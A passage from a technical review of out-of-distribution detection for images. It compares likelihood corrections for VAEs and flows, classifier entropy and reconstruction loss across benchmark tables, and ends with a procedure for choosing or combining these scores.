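| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.983 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.553 | 0.877 |
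| Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.955 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.524 | 0.608 | 0.955 |
| SVHN, constant images | 1.000 | 0.136 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 |

Regret is the only score that never does worse than guessing on these pairs. The PNG correction does better on SVHN, though, and regret's values for LSUN and CelebA are too low for reliable detection. Regret also does worse than raw likelihood for the VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 (0.924 against 0.982).

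The choice of compressor matters more here than it did for Serrà and colleagues, who saw little difference between compressors on Glow and PixelCNN++. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, PNG gives 0.946 and JPEG 2000 gives 0.553.

The background ratio is sensitive to how the models are trained, and two versions of it fail on different datasets. Xiao and colleagues tried corruption rates of 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the best, but the AUROC on SVHN was still only 0.265. Liu and Zeng got 0.732 on the same pair with a different VAE, but only 0.032 on MNIST, compared with 0.792 in the table.

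### Why corrections for flows transfer poorly to VAEs

The background ratio relies on small differences in how well two models predict individual pixels. Xiao and colleagues argue that when both models are VAEs, their short latent codes smooth out the background, so their predictions differ little.

The compression method can fail with a VAE, because a file's size is the same whichever model produced the likelihood, but a VAE's likelihoods vary less from dataset to dataset. Noise averaged 5.33 bits per dimension more than CIFAR-10 under Glow and 6.60 more under PixelCNN, but only 1.86 more under the VAE. If the compressor needs, say, 2.5 bits per dimension more for noise than for a photograph, subtracting file size leaves a clear gap for Glow and PixelCNN but makes noise rank as more in-distribution than the photograph for the VAE, as in the example with invented numbers.

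The reported failure on noise is doubtful because the VAE's published average for noise, 5.98 bits, is below the possible minimum of 8. With a true value of at least 8, the gap would be at least 3.88 bits, and the correction would probably work. A mix-up of units may explain the low figure. Xiao and colleagues describe the gap in "nats", and 5.98 nats equals 8.6 bits, which is possible for noise. Subtracting a file size in bits from a likelihood in nats would lower the scores of noisy images the most. Liu and Zeng also found an AUROC of 0.042 on noise, but they followed much of the same setup and could have repeated the error.

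Even if the noise result is wrong, the poor values for LSUN, CelebA and KMNIST remain.

### The same corrections on flows

The type of model cannot explain every failure, because the corrections are also unreliable on flows. Kim and Yoon applied four of them to ResFlow (AUROC values):

| Trained on, tested on | Compressed size | Two-sided likelihood | Two-sided length of *z* | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
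| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.923 | 0.795 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.207 | 0.972 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.006 | 0.087 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
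| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.942 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

All four greatly improve on raw likelihood's AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But every column contains a value below 0.4, and a detector that combined several statistics had an AUROC of 0.405 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The value of 0.006 for the length of *z* could arise if the flow gives MNIST digits lengths far from $\sqrt d$. In that case, it would be better to center the test on the lengths of validation inliers instead.

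The compression result for SVHN against CIFAR-10 is 0.991 here, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.518 that Xiao and colleagues got using Glow. The flows differ, and the compressors or their settings may differ too, so neither value reliably predicts another model's result.

Osada and colleagues found similarly uneven results with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The compression method scored an AUROC of 0.878 on LSUN's living rooms but 0.050 on its towers, and the background ratio scored 0.008 on uniform noise. Testing a correction only on SVHN would miss these failures.

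### Restoring damaged images and using several levels of code

Error reduction, the method of Liu and Zeng, trains a VAE to restore the original image from a damaged copy. To damage a 32-by-32 image, they keep every fourth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result to the original size, which makes it blocky. The VAE should then restore images like those it was trained on better than other images.

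Let $\tilde x$ be the damaged image, $\hat x$ the restored one, and *e* the error between two images. With the sign reversed so that higher means more suspicious, the score is

$$S(x) = e(x, \hat x) - e(x, \tilde x) - \lambda\big[L(x) - L(\tilde x)\big]$$

The first two terms measure how little the VAE improved the image. The last term uses the change in PNG size to correct for damage changing some images much more than others.

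With CIFAR-10 as inliers, the AUROC was 0.954 on SVHN and 1.000 on both noise and constant images. The average over seven OOD datasets was 0.886, about the same as the 0.885 they measured for likelihood regret, but the method processed 187 images per second, compared with 1.2 for likelihood regret. They chose the type and amount of damage by comparing average results on the OOD datasets, so the published average may be slightly optimistic. Performance was worst without the compression term.

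The method still did poorly on photographs, with an AUROC of 0.654 on LSUN and 0.621 on CelebA, lower than the 0.833 and 0.676 of a plain VAE in the same comparison. Like the other corrections, it improved detection of simple images but made detection worse elsewhere.

Hierarchical VAEs change the structure of the code instead. They arrange it in levels, each of which depends on the one above:

$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\cdots p(z_{L-1} \mid z_L)\,p(z_L)$$

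The detector in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn and colleagues, 2021) compares likelihoods based on different levels of a hierarchical VAE. The reasoning is that the lower levels store details such as edges, which many image datasets share, while the upper levels store more of what is specific to the training data. A ratio between levels can reduce the influence of shared detail without a separately trained background model, but it requires training a hierarchical VAE instead of an ordinary one. Adding levels is not enough if the score is still raw likelihood. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very deep hierarchy reduced the inversion only slightly and gave much worse likelihood estimates.

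### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon propose changing the input before measuring its likelihood. Their 2026 method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), builds on the observation that noise makes house numbers less likely under a flow. If *Q* is the OOD distribution and one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its images, the average log-likelihood of inliers exceeds that of the noisy images by at least

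$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

This bound rises with $\sigma$. A detector doesn't know which images are OOD, however, and adding the same noise to every image would also make inliers less likely. SPEM therefore adds more noise to images that look less like stored inliers:

1. Train a flow on the inliers.
2. Pass the inliers through ResNet-152, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store the internal features it computes for each one. Limit unusually large feature values.
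3. Compute the same features for a new image and find its highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ to any stored inlier.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the image, where $\alpha$ is 0.4.
5. Use the flow's negative log-likelihood for the noisy image as the score.

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 of the 256 brightness levels. An image with a similarity of 0.70 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 31 levels.

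Kim and Yoon tested ten dataset pairs, the same ones as in the ResFlow table above. They also tested two simpler versions. One discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. The other omits the flow and uses low similarity as the score. The four pairs on which the AUROC values differed noticeably were:

| Trained on, tested on | SPEM | Noise without the image | Similarity without the flow |
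|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

On the other six pairs, all three scores were above 0.998. So SPEM avoids the failures of the earlier corrections on these pairs, but similarity alone does too, and it matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten.

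Pure noise works because its standard deviation depends on similarity alone, and the noise contains no other information about the image. A noise image has 3,072 independent values, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 1.3%. If the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, its score ranks images almost exactly as similarity does. Detection therefore relies on the pretrained features, and the flow only converts their result into a likelihood.

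Kim and Yoon interpret the experiment as evidence that a flow's likelihoods depend more on entropy than on image content. The result is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the corrected likelihood detects unfamiliar content, because ResNet-152 learned to recognize content from labeled photographs outside the inlier data. The other corrections had no such information. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this difference, don't claim that SPEM beats similarity, and treat raw likelihood on the same flow as the fair comparison.

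A control experiment tested whether the flow can add anything by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that separated inliers from OOD inputs only moderately well. With SVHN as inliers, this artificial similarity had an AUROC of about 0.76, and SPEM raised it to between 0.78 and 0.82. The flow must have supplied the extra information, since the random numbers were unrelated to the images. But ResFlow's raw likelihood already had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same three pairs. Adding noise according to a poor similarity measure apparently destroyed much of the flow's own ability to detect OOD inputs.

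In another test, on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, SPEM matched or beat similarity when the corruption clearly changed the image's entropy. Similarity did better on geometric changes, which leave entropy largely the same.

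## Choosing between reconstruction loss and classifier entropy, or using both

Predictive entropy takes almost no extra computation if a classifier is already running, while reconstruction loss requires a second network. Whether that network is worth training depends on how the two scores perform on the same images, and few studies have measured both.

### OD-test

The main early comparison is OD-test. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed it because a detector tuned on one kind of outlier may recognize only that kind. Each experiment uses three datasets:

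1. Train a model, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, on the inliers.
2. Choose the threshold that best separates held-out inliers from a first outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new inliers and a second outlier dataset, in equal numbers.

The inliers came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or STL-10 (96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes). These datasets also served as outliers, along with notMNIST and two kinds of noise. Every method ran on all 308 compatible triplets. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

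To show why the third dataset matters, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the inliers from images in the first outlier dataset. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on the third was 68%.

The other methods included thresholds on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, on maximum softmax probability (MSP) and on the likelihood from PixelCNN++. Two more used the entropy of averaged predictions. One averaged seven passes through a network with dropout left on, and the other averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks. The study did not test the entropy of a single ordinary prediction, and its autoencoder was not variational.

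Reconstruction error was nearly perfect with MNIST as the inliers, but its accuracy fell quickly on more complex images. The entropy scores were not reliable either. A simple classifier trained on the logits did better than both, and distance to the nearest training image in raw pixel space beat both MSP and the five-network ensemble on average. PixelCNN++ did worse than reconstruction error on every dataset and sometimes worse than guessing. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that its likelihoods are unreliable far from the training data. Likelihood inversion could also contribute, because a threshold tuned on low-likelihood noise would accept simple images with unusually high likelihood.

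ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. For example, an accuracy of 78% with a 5% false-alarm rate would mean a detection rate of 61%.

The autoencoder's decision rule was unusual. It flagged an image if

$$\big(e(x)-\mu\big)^2 > \tau$$

where $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error. With $\mu = 0$ this is an ordinary threshold, but with $\mu$ near the typical inlier error it flags errors that are too low as well as too high. Shafaei and colleagues found that inliers had similar errors while outliers could fall on either side, and that the rule improved accuracy. However, they tuned the rule on the first outlier dataset. If all those outliers have high errors, a $\mu$ far below the inlier errors works just as well, and the rule then misses outliers with low errors. A user without OOD data could instead set $\mu$ to the median error of some inliers and choose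 $\tau$ from the validation scores of others.

The two-sided rule may also explain why autoencoders with Bernoulli cross-entropy did better than those with squared error, the opposite of what Yong and colleagues found for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. Because of its brightness bias, the Bernoulli score can be unusually low for unfamiliar images, but a two-sided rule can still flag them. OD-test did not include SVHN, so it provides no direct evidence about house numbers.

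### Later comparisons on the same data

No published comparison of VAE reconstruction loss and predictive entropy at one inlier validation threshold has turned up, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest is *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), which reports AUROC values for both scores on the same data. It covers four classifier designs for MNIST and four for Fashion-MNIST, with five training runs each. Their training data included artificial images that are ambiguous between two classes, so ambiguous test images count as inliers. The table shows how well each score separated four groups of test images from ordinary inliers:

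| Test images | MNIST, entropy | MNIST, VAE | Fashion-MNIST, entropy | Fashion-MNIST, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other dataset | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Corrupted inliers | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Inliers altered to fool the classifier | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ambiguous inliers | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the VAE detects outliers perfectly when the inliers are digits but does no better than guessing when they are clothes, while entropy performs about the same in both cases. The paper attributes the VAE's failure on clothes to copying. The loss may also matter, since switching from Bernoulli to Gaussian loss corrected the ranking for Yong and colleagues' VAE on this pair.

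The VAE's reconstruction loss detected corrupted and deliberately altered images better than classifier entropy did, whichever dataset the VAE was trained on. The advantage on deliberately altered images could be larger against a stronger attack, because such an attack can push the classifier's confidence in a wrong class close to 100%.

Entropy had its best results in the last row, where it separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones better than it separated clothes from ordinary digits. This is a drawback for OOD detection because ambiguous digits are inliers. A threshold low enough to catch most clothes would probably flag most ambiguous digits as well.

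A third score did better than entropy on the first row in both directions, with an AUROC of 0.98 for MNIST and 0.95 for Fashion-MNIST. It is the Mahalanobis distance between the classifier's internal features for an input and those for training images in the predicted class. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) likewise finds that scores from internal features are typically better at detecting OOD inputs, while scores from the output layer are better at detecting the classifier's mistakes. It recommends using both kinds of score.

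Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, applied a procedure much like OD-test to chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and included VAEs. The three best detectors that used only the classifier were more accurate than every reconstruction method, except on retinal photographs. The top detectors used Mahalanobis distance or a small classifier trained on internal features, so this result doesn't show that entropy is better than reconstruction loss. The methods ranked in almost the opposite order from OD-test, even though the two studies shared code. Cao and colleagues searched extensively for good settings and attribute the difference to the data and tasks, so the ranking of methods on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to their ranking on medical images.

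The DataEval tutorial does apply one threshold rule to a VAE and a classifier-based score, but the latter is not entropy. It is the distance between an image's logits and those of the nearest training images. With each cut-off at the 95th percentile of training scores, the results on the unfamiliar digits 8 and 9 were:

| Score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between logits (cosine) | 4.8% | 37.0% |
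| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| VAE reconstruction error | 6.1% | 4.8% |

The tutorial estimates that the VAE needs 10 to 20 times as much training as it had here.

### Inputs that one or both scores miss

House numbers (SVHN) are the clearest example of OOD inputs that reconstruction loss misses. Xiao and colleagues show that their VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs images from several other datasets very well, and Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 VAE had an AUROC of 0.045 on SVHN. *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for MSP on the same pair of datasets. The two values come from papers with different setups, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

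However, entropy isn't always reliable on house numbers, and a user who trains only one classifier could get one that detects them poorly. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier five times with the standard loss, and some runs confidently assigned house numbers to CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC of entropy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the runs, compared with 1.3 for the paper's own loss.

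Speech with background noise shows the opposite pattern. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed restaurant noise into recordings and fed them to a network that recognizes speech sounds. The noise barely affected the network's predictions, so MSP separated the noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.68, while a detector that also used reconstructions reached 0.95.

Both scores fail to detect unfamiliar diseases in chest X-rays. Cao and colleagues trained on ten lung and chest conditions and used four others as OOD data: an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass and a collapsed lung. None of their methods was significantly more accurate than guessing across all repeated trials, on frontal or side views. This may be because most of an X-ray with a nodule looks like any other X-ray, so the VAE can reconstruct nearly all of it and the classifier's entropy need not be high. Combining the two scores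 cannot help if neither contains information that distinguishes the unfamiliar diseases from the familiar ones.

### Combining the scores into one

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector adds what they call an abnormality module to a classifier:

1. Train the classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal features.
2. Freeze both.
3. Train a few extra layers to distinguish clean training examples from artificially damaged ones, using information that includes the squared reconstruction error at each position.
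4. Use the output of these layers as the score.

This is the detector that did much better than MSP on noisy speech. Its damaged training examples contained white, pink or brown noise, while the test recordings contained real noise from places such as airports and trains, so the module also worked on types of noise it wasn't trained on. It also raised the AUROC on Chinese speech from 0.79 to 0.90, and the average AUROC on MNIST from 0.93 to 1.00.

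The MNIST result is less informative because digits are simple inliers, for which reconstruction usually works well, and because one of the five tests used Gaussian noise, which was also used to damage training examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test the module on CIFAR-10, where copying is a problem. They also did not separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of training on damaged examples.

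READ combines a classifier with a separately trained autoencoder. Pixel errors and classifier outputs have different scales and meanings, so Jiang and colleagues first convert the reconstruction error into a distance between classifier features. Let $f(x)$ be the internal features of an image and $f(\hat x)$ those of its reconstruction. With higher values meaning more suspicious, the score is

$$S(x) = \min_k D\big(f(x), \mu_k\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(\hat x)\big)$$

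where $\mu_k$ is the mean feature vector of class *k* and *D* is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The first term measures how far the image is from the nearest class, and the second how much the autoencoder changed the features. The classifier's part is therefore a distance and not entropy.

Jiang and colleagues include the factor $\lambda$ because the autoencoder reconstructs some OOD images well. They divide OOD images into three groups by complexity, measured by compressed file size. Images simpler than the inliers tend to have lower reconstruction errors, images of similar complexity have about the same errors, and more complex images have higher ones. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for an image whose complexity is within the inlier range and to 1 for any other image, so reconstruction error counts more when the complexity is unusual. The range excludes the simplest and most complex 5% of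 training images.

They also measured the two terms separately, without this adjustment. The table shows detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over nine OOD datasets, with AUROC in brackets. CIFAR-10 images were the inliers.

| Classifier | Class distance alone | Reconstruction alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 53.7% (0.902) | 44.7% (0.754) | 62.4% (0.908) |
| Classifier retrained for detection | 86.3% (0.972) | 21.3% (0.591) | 87.6% (0.975) |

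Adding reconstruction loss raised the detection rate by almost 9 points with the existing classifier but only about 1 point with the retrained one. Retraining the classifier helped much more than adding an autoencoder, though many users cannot retrain theirs.

With the complexity adjustment and a small ODIN-style change to the input, the average for the existing classifier rose to 71.5%, compared with 44.8% for MSP. But the averages conceal a loss on images that resemble the inliers:

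| OOD dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | READ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 51.7% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Textures | 40.5% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 39.5% | 25.8% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 28.2% | 23.5% |

On scenes and CIFAR-100 images, the distance did worse than MSP, and READ did slightly worse than the distance. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, READ detected 5.0% of the OOD images, the same as flagging images at random.

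Other designs use a single model to classify and reconstruct. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, describes networks that learn both tasks at the same time. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a VAE that also classifies, and reports that the VAE's reconstruction error helps identify inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts with high confidence.

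### Flagging when either score is high

A simpler combination keeps the two scores separate and flags an input if either exceeds its own threshold. No extra training is necessary, but the false alarms of the two detectors add up. If each threshold flags 2.5% of inliers, then

$$P(\text{either flags}) \le P(\text{first flags}) + P(\text{second flags}) = 2.5\% + 2.5\% = 5\%$$

The limit holds however the scores are related. If they flag inliers independently, the combined rate is $1 - 0.975^2 = 4.94\%$, and if they always flag the same inliers, it is 2.5%. With 10,000 validation images, the conformal rule puts each cut-off at the 9,751st smallest score. The rule needs at least 39 validation images, compared with 19 for a single 5% threshold.

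If many false alarms overlap, the combined rate will be well below 5%, and the detector will miss OOD inputs that it could have caught. To raise the rate to 5%, one can use part of the validation set to convert both scores to p-values, take the smaller p-value for each image, and use the rest of the validation set to choose a single cut-off for these smaller p-values.

Splitting the budget makes each score less sensitive. Suppose both scores are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on inliers, and have the same spread on three invented OOD datasets. Complex images raise the mean reconstruction loss by 3 and leave entropy unchanged. Simple images lower reconstruction loss by 1.4 and raise entropy by 3. The third dataset raises both by 1.5. All the rules in the table have a false-alarm rate of about 5%:

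| Rule | Complex images | Simple images | Moderate rise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss alone | 91% | 0.1% | 44% |
| Entropy alone | 5% | 91% | 44% |
| Sum of the two scores | 68% | 30% | 68% |
| Either score, 2.5% each | 85% | 85% | 54% |

Flagging inputs on either score does about 6 points worse on the datasets where one score alone works best, but it avoids the near-total failures. Adding the scores works better when both provide moderate evidence, but it does badly on simple images because their low reconstruction loss cancels much of the rise in entropy.

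The budget also has to cover every additional threshold. If the reconstruction rule flags losses that are too low as well as too high, each of its two thresholds gets 1.25%, leaving 2.5% for entropy. The budget doesn't have to be split equally, so a user who mostly expects noise or sensor faults could assign 4% to reconstruction loss and 1% to entropy.

### A decision procedure

1. Check whether class labels are available. Without them there is no classifier and no predictive entropy, so reconstruction loss is the natural choice of the two. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), for example, uses a VAE's reconstruction loss to judge how far to trust a model that predicts future states of an environment. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes such scores as attractive for radar because they need no labels, run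 quickly and work with strict false-alarm limits. An ordinary autoencoder is worth trying as well. Osada and colleagues preferred one to a VAE because VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry, which makes the error large even for inliers.

2. If a classifier exists, calculate entropy first, then consider what kind of shift to expect. For new classes in images that otherwise resemble the inliers, entropy is the better choice. *Generative Cross-Entropy* measured an AUROC of 0.862 for entropy with a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, a type of pair on which Jiang and colleagues found that reconstruction error hardly differs. For noise, corruption or a faulty sensor, reconstruction loss is more likely to help. If many inliers are ambiguous, entropy will spend much of the false-alarm budget on them.

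3. Compare the complexity of the inliers with that of the inputs the detector may encounter, for instance by compressing both as PNG files. If the inliers are simpler, an upper threshold on reconstruction loss should work. If some OOD inputs could be simpler than the inliers, as with house numbers and CIFAR-10, use a two-sided threshold or rely on the classifier. If their complexity is similar, reconstruction loss may add little. Without example OOD inputs, blurred and noisy copies of inliers can at least show which way the loss moves.

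4. Consider the cost. A reconstruction score needs another network, training time and one more pass per input, and READ also has to run the classifier on the reconstruction. All the methods that Cao and colleagues timed were fast enough for possible online use, so training and tuning may be a greater obstacle than speed. A Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's features avoids training a second network, but it was the slowest classifier-based method in their tests.

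5. If both scores seem useful, set the two thresholds within one false-alarm budget and test them on several OOD datasets, including simple, complex and inlier-like images. Compare this combination with each score alone at the same total false-alarm rate. The second score is worth keeping if it substantially raises the lowest detection rate without losing too much on the inputs that matter most.
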